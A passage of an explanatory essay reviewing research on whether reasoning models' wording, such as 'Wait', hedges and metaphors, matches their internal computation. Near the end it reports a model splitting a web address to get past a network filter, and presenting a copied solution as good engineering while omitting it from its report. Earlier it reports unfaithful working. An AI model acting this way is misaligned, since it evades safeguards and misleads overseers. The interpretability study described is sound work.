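The change doesn't show which explanation is right, because dense jargon could be an efficient language, a by-product of training or a result of drift. The pressure to save tokens that Clark and colleagues proposed would also encourage it. Dense jargon is also very different from repeating "illusions". Anthropic's description applies to Mythos 5 and shouldn't be extended to later models such as Opus 5.5, whose answers are plainer.

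### Taking away "Wait"

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 noticed that phrases with "Wait" emerged as the model's reasoning improved during training, which suggested that the word might be helping. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this by stopping models from writing it, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*.

In one experiment, researchers banned "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and 14 other words. At each step, their program replaced the score of every banned token with a large negative number, so it always chose a different token. The model's weights stayed the same.

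On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, they report these results:

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words banned | Tokens, normal | Tokens, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

The models wrote 14 to 31 per cent less and did about as well. On AIME 2024 and the easier AMC 2023, the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6. Each model had roughly five attempts at each problem, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

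The models also kept checking their work without the banned words. In one example, Qwen3-32B without the ban derived much the same algebra five times, interrupting itself with phrases such as "let me check again". With the words banned, it still noticed and discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. At least in this case, the checking that "Wait" usually introduces didn't depend on the word.

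Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt designed to make the models skip their reasoning. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 40 per cent and Qwen3-32B's to 20 per cent. Some of the fall may be due to the much smaller token limit in this condition. Still, the whole trace seems to matter much more than the banned words.

The ban lowered other models' scores more. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about images, fell from 34.75 to 27.5 per cent on one set of visual problems while writing 60 per cent less. Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues think these models lost more because they learned to reason by distillation, from other models' traces, while Qwen3-32B learned by reinforcement learning. But the distilled models were also the smallest, so their size could be the reason.

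*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on an even smaller distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Lowering the scores of "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and a few other expressions shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens, with little loss of accuracy at any of five levels of difficulty. So being small and distilled doesn't by itself make a model depend on such words. Problem difficulty may matter more, since the distilled Qwen3 models also performed fairly well without them on the easier AMC 2023.

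That experiment also helps explain why "wait" is so common. Inserting a single "wait" made the word about 100 times more likely over the next 20 tokens. If the original probability at each position were 0.0001, the chance of at least one more "wait" in those tokens would rise from 0.2 per cent to about 18 per cent. A trace with ten "waits" may therefore contain far fewer than ten independent reasons to reconsider.

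### What the ban changes besides the words

A model can replace a banned phrase with another one. "Actually" was not banned, so a model could write "Actually, that's wrong" instead of "Wait, that's wrong". The experiment shows that many models can do without the banned words, which is strong evidence against the idea that "Wait" itself drives the reasoning. But the models may still need some way of marking a correction.

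The ban was also much broader than its name suggests. It covered everyday words such as "but", "now" and "any", and applied to any token that contained a banned word. That rule would also ban "know" and "many", though Wang and colleagues removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh"). A model that can't write "but" may do worse simply because it has to write awkward English.

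The token limit could hide some of the harm from the ban. Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as wrong if it ran past 32,768 tokens before finishing. Because the ban shortened the traces, it may have let some attempts reach a correct answer before the limit, and these could have offset others in which the reasoning got worse. Reporting accuracy separately for the attempts that finished both with and without the ban would help separate these effects.

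Any edit can also produce text that is unfamiliar to the model. During reinforcement learning, the model practised continuing traces full of its own recurring phrases. If an experimenter deletes those phrases and the model then fails, the phrases may have been useful, or the model may be bad at continuing text unlike anything it has written. Banning the phrases during generation reduces this problem, because the model chooses the remaining words itself, but doesn't eliminate it. The losses in the distilled models could have either cause.

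One control would be to remove something irrelevant from the trace instead, chosen so that the model assigns the edited text the same probability as the trace without "Wait". If accuracy fell by the same amount, the drop would be due to the unfamiliar text. If removing "Wait" lowered accuracy more, the word was probably contributing to the model's performance.

### Gibberish that depended on the server

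Illegible traces would be an extreme case of strange vocabulary, and an experiment on DeepSeek-R1 seemed to show that they were common. In 2025, a researcher who writes as Jozdien had R1 answer 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, with the multiple-choice options removed. GPT-4o scored each trace for how hard it was to read. The average score was 4.30, and Jozdien reported that 29.4 per cent of the traces scored 7 or more. Some were strings of unrelated words and fragments of several languages.

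In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code and questions. The main change was the company running the model, which was Targon in Jozdien's experiment and Novita in nostalgebraist's. With Novita, the average score was 2.28, and no trace scored above 5.

R1 also did better on Novita. It answered 40.5 per cent of the questions correctly and 28.8 per cent incorrectly, compared with 36.6 and 40.3 per cent on Targon (the rest were partly correct). On the questions where Targon's traces were hardest to read, R1 got 78 per cent wrong on Targon and 48 per cent wrong on Novita. Both providers apparently used the same compressed form of the weights, so nostalgebraist suspects that Targon set the model up incorrectly. DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so there is no official version to compare with.

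Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims. A reader who saw only the Targon traces might have concluded that R1 had developed a private language for hard science problems, but a fault in the software used to run the model is a more likely cause.

Jozdien still thinks that models make some use of illegible text, and points out that a worse way of reasoning could be better than none. This is a fair objection to the comparison between providers, which shows that R1 did better with readable traces but not how it would have done if it had stopped when the gibberish began. In another of Jozdien's experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, the readability of a trace had very little overall correlation with whether its answer was correct.

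*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning with open models, and warns about relying on a language model to grade it. Different graders can give inconsistent scores, and some may mark a trace down for containing Chinese even when the Chinese makes sense. These problems don't account for the strange words in o3's traces, which Nostalgebraist regards as a different phenomenon from R1's random fragments.

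### A phrase's meaning and the computation its tokens allow

Even if a carefully controlled experiment showed that removing "Wait" lowers accuracy, the word's meaning might not be the reason. Each token a model writes adds another pass through the network's layers, and later tokens can use the activations from that pass. The model might use the extra pass from "Wait" to work on the problem, as a person might say "well, let me see" while thinking about a difficult question.

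A fixed word can help in this way only to a limited extent. Within the network, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, and it can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through the sampled token. If the model always writes "Wait" at a certain point, the word adds no information about the problem. The extra pass lets the network do more work in parallel, but it can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps. Writing "17 × 24 = 408" can lengthen the chain, because the network starts its next calculation with 408 already in the text.

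The more predictable a token is, the less information it can carry. A token with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a "Wait" with a probability of 0.9 carries about 0.15 bits. In a comment on 1a3orn's typology, one reader points out that an ordinary choice of adjective, such as a "firm", "robust" or "sound" plan, could carry information that people overlook. A choice among eight equally likely adjectives would carry 3 bits. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to build a separate code on top of them.

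An experimenter could separate these possibilities by stopping a model just before it writes "Wait" and having it continue from four versions of the trace. The first keeps "Wait", the second omits it, the third replaces it with meaningless filler of the same number of tokens, and the fourth paraphrases it, perhaps as "I should redo that step". In each case, the experimenter would have to prevent the model from writing "Wait" immediately afterwards.

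If the model did equally well with "Wait", a paraphrase, filler, or nothing in its place, "Wait" would be a habit with no effect on the answer. If filler worked as well as "Wait" and omitting the word made results worse, the model would be benefiting from the extra computation. If the paraphrase worked and the filler didn't, the meaning would matter. If only "Wait" worked, the model might have learned to treat that token as a cue. One reader of the typology says she does something similar, chanting "math math math" in her head when she wants to start thinking about mathematics.

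## Comparisons of wording with internal activations

Removing "Wait" from a trace can show whether the answer depends on the word, but not what the network was computing when it produced the word. Finding that out requires comparing the text with the network's activations.

### Reading and changing activations

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input instead of text. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model is going to answer "yes" to a question. They record the activation h at some layer for many questions, note the model's eventual answers, and fit the formula

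p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each weight times its matching number in h. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 3 gives about 0.95.

If the probe predicts well on new questions, the activations contain information about the answer at that point, but the model may not use it. A probe can also rely on anything that accompanied the answer in its training examples. If a model always wrote "wait" when it reconsidered something, a probe for reconsidering might only detect "wait".

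Steering tests whether a pattern in the activations has any effect. Researchers choose a direction v, which is a list of numbers as long as h, and add some multiple of it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the direction. To find v, researchers usually average the activations over examples of some behaviour and subtract the average over a broader set.

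If adding a direction v to a model's activations changes its behaviour, then v can influence that behaviour, but perhaps only in a trivial way. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model computes the score of token i as uᵢ·h, where h is the final activation and uᵢ is that token's list of weights. Adding v, scaled by a number α, to the final activation changes the score by α(uᵢ·v). A direction that lines up with the weights for "wait" will therefore produce more "waits", whatever the task. A large α can also disrupt the model so badly that almost any behaviour changes.

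### Directions that produce backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for directions in the activations of reasoning models that control several behaviours, including expressing uncertainty and backtracking, which they define as abandoning one approach to try another. They studied three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The models wrote reasoning traces for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the behaviour in each part of a trace. The team then computed a direction for each behaviour and tested it on 50 new tasks. Adding the direction for backtracking or uncertainty increased that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the behaviour.

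This experiment identifies backtracking by its wording, both when finding the direction and when measuring its effect, so a direction that only made a model write "Wait, another approach" more often could have been mistaken for one that causes backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues excluded the crudest cases by avoiding early layers, where the directions were closely related to particular tokens.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. At layer 10, directions computed from these activations produced more backtracking than a direction computed from the backtracking itself. Something that makes "Wait" more likely is apparently present well before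 the model writes it.

They also ran the same traces through Llama 3.1 8B, the base model from which DeepSeek had made the reasoning model, and computed a direction from its activations. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The base model's direction made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as the reasoning model's own direction did, but neither direction had this effect on the base model.

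The base model already had much the same internal signal, but the signal led to "Wait" only after further training. This shows how the training claim and the computation claim can both be partly true. The word accompanies something inside the network, but training determined that the network would respond to it with that word.

Ward and colleagues also checked whether their direction simply raised the scores of "wait" and "but". The direction from layer 10 of the base model did not, while directions from later layers did but were worse at producing backtracking.

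The direction did not work well as a probe for backtracking, because it was present through much of a trace and backtracking sometimes happened without it. Adding random noise to the activations also produced some extra "Waits", though fewer than adding the direction did. Ward and colleagues suspect that several directions contribute to backtracking. They examined only one reasoning model.

The paper measured success by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". It found that this share agreed acceptably with judgments by GPT-4o and by people, but those judgments were also based only on the text.

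### Whether the answer changes when the model writes "Wait"

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can measure whether a model reconsiders its answer without relying on the wording of the trace. They can train a probe to predict, from the model's internal activations, which option it will finally choose, and apply the probe throughout the trace. If "Wait" marks a real change, the probe's prediction should often change at about the same time.

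In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared wording with internal activations in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Ordinary probes, which use the activation of a single token, did little better than chance, so they used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines their activations. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each unfinished trace and judge whether the trace had reached an answer.

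On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict R1's final answer long before Gemini could find one in the text. For a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90 per cent before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and Gemini improved at similar rates over the course of R1's trace.

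Gemini also marked the steps (paragraphs) in which R1 appeared to backtrack, reconsider or suddenly realise something. Boppana and colleagues divided 522 of R1's MMLU traces into two groups. In 215 of them, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90 per cent from start to finish. The marked steps were about half as common in these confident traces:

| Type of step | Per 1,000 steps, confident traces | Per 1,000 steps, other traces |
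|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 |
| Sudden realisation | 4 | 9 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 45 |

These figures don't support the strong claim in the paper's abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. If traces in the two groups had the same average length, about 24 per cent of the marked steps would be in the confident group. The other group also includes traces without any large shift, such as one in which the probe stayed at 70 per cent throughout.

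Question difficulty could explain the difference between the groups. A hard question makes the final answer less certain, and a model may have learned to write "wait" more often when a question looks hard. Uncertainty and "wait" would then tend to occur together even if no particular "wait" was related to a change in the answer.

Timing within a trace is a better test, but the results are mixed. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next. On MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond, R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one. GPT-OSS tended to write its reconsiderations before the shifts. Much of this changed with a different threshold or number of steps.

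A phrase might describe a shift in the model's activations if it comes after the shift, or help cause the shift if it comes before, since the model's earlier words are part of its input. Both could happen in the same trace, in which case no simple rule about timing would hold.

In some cases the wording and the probe agreed closely. One question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. R1 first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90 per cent. At step 38, R1 considered how Python 3 differs and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

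The probe would miss many real checks, however. If R1 recalculates a step and gets the same result, there is no reason for its answer to shift. Lee and colleagues found that most backtracking passages recheck a single fact or calculation, so such checks may well be the most common kind. The lack of a shift after a "Wait" is therefore only weak evidence that the model wasn't really checking.

There is better evidence that much of the text on easy questions is unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, and used the probe's answer. This kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy with 68 per cent fewer tokens. The omitted text, including any "Waits", would therefore have contributed very little to R1's score.

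A model can also backtrack without writing a word like "Wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this in models that carry out their intermediate steps in activations instead of text. It counts a reversal when one answer leads for at least three steps in a row, and a different one later leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. One version of the model reversed its answer in 32 per cent of cases. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Only 52 per cent of the reversals ended at the correct answer.

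### Starting from activations instead of phrases

Most of these experiments began with a phrase or a label for some text, and then looked for a matching pattern in the network. *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2025) began with the activations instead. The researchers had Microsoft's Phi-4 attempt several kinds of problem, including the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. A clustering program sorted the activations from layer 17 into 50 groups. The researchers, with help from a language model, then examined the tokens in each group and the surrounding text to work out what Phi-4 was doing.

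The team labelled one group "nearest neighbour", because it accompanied the method of always travelling to the closest unvisited city. They labelled another "compare and verify". They then computed a direction for each group and added it to Phi-4's activations as the model worked on new problems.

The nearest-neighbour direction increased the proportion of routes built by that method by up to 56 per cent, and the compare-and-verify direction increased the number of checks in the text by up to 655 per cent. These are the largest effects across six layers and a range of strengths, so a typical effect would be smaller. The directions were also not very specific. For example, the one for computing distances increased checks by up to 199 per cent.

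The nearest-neighbour result is better evidence about reasoning than a count of "wait" and "hmm", because it concerns the routes themselves. Anyone with a table of distances can check whether a route always goes to the closest remaining city, without relying on the model's description of it.

The compare-and-verify group was active mainly on the number that gave a route's total length, and not particularly on words such as "check". Lippl and colleagues noticed that checks often came soon after these numbers, guessed that the activations helped cause them, and confirmed this by steering. Someone who collected Phi-4's checking phrases and examined only the activations on those phrases would probably have missed this. If Claude organises problems in an unusual way, the relevant activations may also be on ordinary words.

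### Features that respond to reasoning words

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation down into features, most of which are inactive at any one time. Researchers train it to reconstruct activations from as few features as possible, typically by minimising

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z lists how active each feature is, and the columns of W give the features' directions. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, multiplied by a penalty, λ. Researchers then name a feature based on the texts that activate it most. A feature can reveal a recurring pattern that no one had thought to look for. But the name is an interpretation, and the model may not use the pattern in the way the name suggests.

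According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), several teams have used sparse autoencoder features to look for signs of reasoning. Some selected features that were much more active on reasoning traces than on direct answers. Galichin and colleagues selected features that were active on a list of reasoning words. Either method can select features that track how models write about reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, because traces contain more of both than direct answers do.

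Ma and colleagues show mathematically why an autoencoder might favour the words. Suppose an activation has two parts of equal size. One comes from a stock word such as "wait" and has a size of 1 in a single direction. The other represents the content of the reasoning and is spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 in each. If all the directions are at right angles, the formula above reduces every number by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. With λ at 0.4, the part for "wait" shrinks to 0.8 and the other part is reduced to zero.

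They then tested features from six models in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning traces from ordinary web text and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the web text, for example three words at random positions. This made 45 to 90 per cent of the features more active, depending on the combination.

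That range includes some weak responses. In the 14 combinations involving the three main models, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features responded strongly, so a few words can still activate many of the supposed reasoning features.

Ma and colleagues put 248 of the features that did not respond through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples to each one. It wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the feature stayed almost inactive. Every feature failed the test, and some responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

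A score of 0 out of 248 could partly reflect how hard the test is. A capable model with ten attempts might find counterexamples to nearly any feature, so testing whether a feature with an undisputed meaning passes would be a useful check. The models were also reading short passages of reasoning by people or other models, not solving problems, and a feature that is active when a model works something out might be inactive when it reads a solution.

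Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread over many features, or represented in a way that no single feature captures. Their result is strong evidence against calling a feature "reasoning" just because it is active on reasoning traces. It doesn't refute Ward and colleagues, who used a different method and checked that their direction wasn't just promoting "wait". But the case for that direction would be stronger if it also passed Ma and colleagues' two tests, on text that contains the words without the reasoning and on reasoning written without those words.

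### Sounding unsure and being unsure

Hedges are a simpler case, because there is a way to measure a model's uncertainty without relying on how unsure it sounds. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared the two on general-knowledge questions. For the wording, they had a language model score how doubtful each answer sounded. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" would score higher than "Bournemouth". For the underlying uncertainty, they asked the same question repeatedly, grouped the answers by meaning, and calculated the entropy

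H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the proportion of answers with meaning k. If all ten answers name the same town, the entropy is 0. If five name one town, three another and two a third, it is about 1.03.

Ji and colleagues found a direction corresponding to hedging in the activation of the question's last token, before the model had started its answer. Adding this direction made three small models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on two others.

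Doubtful wording does not consistently track uncertainty about the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, its correlation with entropy was 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and only 0.05 on the third, PopQA.

The figure for PopQA probably exaggerates the gap. A model that replies "I don't know" every time sounds very unsure, yet its entropy is close to 0 because all the replies mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the measure. Llama declined to answer 43 per cent of the PopQA questions, compared with 5 and 9 per cent in the other two sets.

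They also used the direction to make Llama's wording fit the entropy better. On average, Llama's confident false answers fell from 32.4 to 22.3 per cent of questions, while its correct answers fell only from 48.5 to 46.4 per cent. The share of questions it declined to answer rose from 19.1 to 27.9 per cent.

The same problem could affect a probe for any model idiom. If a probe predicts from activations that a model will write "hmm", it may have detected the model's uncertainty or only a tendency to sound uncertain.

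### What Claude is ready to say

All of these experiments used open models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced a study of Claude itself, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its researchers wanted to find concepts that Claude could put into words but hadn't yet. For each layer ℓ, they computed

Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

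The matrix Jℓ measures how a small change to the activation at one token affects the final activation at that token or a later one, averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by Jℓ and converting the result to token scores gives a list of words that the activation makes Claude more likely to write, now or later.

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted "8". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers' lists, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the prediction changed to "6". Swaps like this changed the answer as expected in 70 per cent of 50 questions. The researchers asked whether these concepts are "causally load-bearing". The phrase is usually vague, but here it means that changing the concept changes the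 conclusion.

Most of the study is about content of this kind, but some of its experiments bear on wording. In one, the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Claude also continued a story in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lists, although the word did appear when Claude was asked when the events took place. These results suggest that Claude can control some aspects of its wording without the concepts it uses to answer questions about them.

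Other aspects of wording did depend on such concepts. Claude completed a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" appeared in the lists before Claude had written the line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

The experiment most relevant to Claude's style removed the strongest of these concepts from some of the middle layers. Claude's descriptions of experience became more detached and mechanical, even its description of someone who had just opened a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The quality of its stories fell only slightly. A tendency to write about thoughts and feelings may therefore depend on concepts active in those layers, even though much routine wording does not.

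Claude might produce metaphors like "the disk will not lie to you" in the way it keeps to the past tense, in which case the lists might contain nothing about liars or witnesses. The metaphors could instead be more like its descriptions of experience. Then "witness" might appear in the lists, and removing it might make the prose plainer. The method can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and the study used earlier Claude models than Fable 5.

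### A test for the actor metaphors

The experiments described here deal mostly with words used to express a check or a doubt. None of them tests a metaphor like "the files argue back". Such a test would have to vary the metaphor and the reasoning separately, because the two tend to occur together in Claude's long, complicated projects.

Suppose a model reads one of two passages about a server. The metaphorical version is "The config argues with the note, and the log vouches for the config." The plain version is "The config contradicts the note, and the log supports the config." Both then state that the port is 3000 in the note and 8080 in the config.

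Before the passage, the model sees one of two questions: "Which port is the server probably using?" or "Which port number comes first in the passage?" Only the first requires it to combine the relations between the three documents. There are four conditions in total, and each passage has the same wording under both questions. A real experiment would need hundreds of passages with different metaphors and longer chains of evidence.

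The experimenters would also need a direction that represents people in a dispute. They could compute one from stories about human witnesses who contradict or support each other. These stories would not mention software or use any of the metaphors in the test. They would then measure how active this direction was while the model read each passage. The table gives three possible results, with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10.

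| Condition | Problem organised around actors | Lexical habit | Metaphor affects reasoning only when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor, relations needed | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Metaphor, relations not needed | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Plain wording, relations needed | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain wording, relations not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effect of reasoning is the average of the two conditions that need the relations minus the average of the two that don't. For the first set of numbers, that is 8.5 − 1.5 = 7. The effect of wording, calculated the same way, is 5.5 − 4.5 = 1. The much larger effect of reasoning would support the computation claim, because the model would be using the pattern for human disputes even when nobody had mentioned arguing or vouching.

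If the metaphors were a lexical habit, the effects would be reversed, at 1 for reasoning and 7 for wording. The pattern would be active on "argues" and "vouches" whether or not the model needed the relations. In the last column, the pattern is active only when the model processes a metaphor and also has to reason about the relations, which would resemble the disputed effect of calling crime a beast.

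Even the numbers in the first column would not rule out Murphy's explanation, because evidence and disputes may have a similar structure. A general pattern for one thing counting against another would be active for both witnesses and config files. To exclude this, the experimenters need to test for something that people have and files don't, such as a motive.

They could take pairs of stories in which a witness gives the same testimony, with a grudge in one story and without it in the other, and compute a direction g from the difference. Some of g would probably represent unreliability in general. They could compute another direction, r, from stories about faulty and working instruments, scale it to a length of 1, and remove the overlap:

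g′ = g − (g·r)r

Researchers would then add g′ to the activations for "the config" while the model read the plain passage. If this made the model trust the config less, the model would be treating the file as something that could hold a grudge, which is hard to explain unless it represented the file partly as an actor. Researchers would also need to add random directions of the same size as a control, because noise alone produced extra "Waits" in Ward and colleagues' experiment.

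Subtracting the direction for disputes from the model's activations is another way to test the two explanations. If the metaphors are only a habit of wording, the model should write fewer of them but resolve conflicts between files as well as before. If the model reasons about files as if they were actors, it should make more mistakes about those conflicts, even when it writes in plain language, but not about equally difficult questions of other kinds.

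These experiments all measure a model reading someone else's passage. The claim about Claude concerns its own work, so experimenters would have to repeat the measurements while Claude worked on a real project, with instructions to keep its notes plain. Only Anthropic could do this with Fable 5, because outsiders don't have the weights. Outsiders could test an open model that writes in a similar style, but Claude might work differently.

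A negative result would be less informative than a positive one. Boppana and colleagues could recover almost nothing about R1's final answer by applying ordinary probes to single activations, but they could often predict it with a probe that combined many tokens. A direction for disputes might likewise fail to detect that the model represents its files as actors, even if it does.

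## Cases in which the wording and the computation disagree

Researchers can also ask a model how it did something and compare its explanation with the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found a different one inside the model.

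### Adding 36 and 59

To trace the computation, researchers built a second model that imitates parts of Haiku using 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they estimated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, then removed the weak links, leaving a graph of the main steps from the prompt to the answer. Because this graph describes the second model and might not match Haiku, they tested important steps by suppressing or replacing the same features in Haiku.

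The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One works with approximate sizes, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a total near 92. The other works only with last digits, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carried 1, whereas here the rough path finds the size of the answer separately.

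The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't mention addition. In one academic citation, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of the adding, and that Haiku can use it without any of the usual wording of addition.

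Lindsey and colleagues point out that learning to add and learning to explain addition are separate processes. When people explain a sum in writing, they usually describe carrying, so a model trained to predict such text learns to write "carried the 1". The training rewards matching the human explanation, whether or not that explanation matches the model's own method. A person scoring the reply would also have no reason to mark it down, since the explanation is correct as arithmetic. Haiku's answer, 95, was also already in the conversation when it was asked to explain it, so it could have explained the answer just as it would explain someone else's.

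Other models probably don't add the way schools teach either. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by a kind of rotation. For example, moving nine hours forward from 6 on a ten-hour clock leads to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15.

A textbook explanation can also be roughly right. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, traced how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. A textbook explanation that listed those steps would describe Llama's computation fairly well. The style of an explanation doesn't show whether it is accurate.

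Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then the graphs capture only a small part of what happens. Haiku might therefore do some carrying that the graph doesn't show. Its explanation would still be incomplete, because it leaves out both of the paths the researchers found.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

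Haiku's explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have affected the sum. Working written before an answer can affect it, and Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples of such working.

In one example, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and a graph of its computation showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written in its working. In the other, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so it was apparently guessing.

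The third example used the same cosine, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed Haiku dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then gave as the cosine. Haiku therefore worked backward from the user's answer, although its written steps went forward from the cosine, multiplying 0.8 by 5 to get 4.

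The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model and by changing the prompt. When they suppressed the features for "4" or for dividing by 5, Haiku moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, Haiku changed its working to end at the new suggestion, whereas in the square-root problem it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

A simpler hint test works without access to activations. Experimenters ask a model the same questions with and without a suggested answer, find the cases where the model switches to the suggestion, and count how many of the reasoning traces in those cases mention the hint. They also need a control, because a model sometimes changes its answer by chance. Suppose that 40 answers in 100 switch to the suggested option when there is a hint, and 10 switch to it when there is only an irrelevant remark. The hint then accounts for about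 30 of the 40 switches. If 12 traces mention the hint, the disclosure rate is about 40 per cent (12 of 30), not 30 per cent (12 of 40).

Lindsey and colleagues built their example to bring out this behaviour and already suspected what they would find. The example shows that a model's working can be written to justify an answer that came from elsewhere, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

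### What Mythos 5 did not write

Some examples were found without hint tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the newer model with the denser reasoning text, describes a search for cases where the model's text was inconsistent with its activations. Probes first picked out worrying transcripts based on signs of dishonesty, emotions, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). A Claude-based investigator then examined these transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short description in words.

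In one transcript, Mythos 5 was under a rule against direct internet access, and a filter had blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote, "Let me just try to see if the network is actually reachable." Its next command split the web address into pieces so that the filter wouldn't recognise it. The tool described the activations on those pieces as representing a trick to get past the filter.

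Another transcript resembles a hint test. Mythos 5 was writing code in a project whose stored history contained the finished solution, and the task didn't forbid looking at it. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged the solution and decided to follow it, but presented one of its choices as ordinary good engineering. The tool described this as "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". The final report to the user didn't mention the solution.

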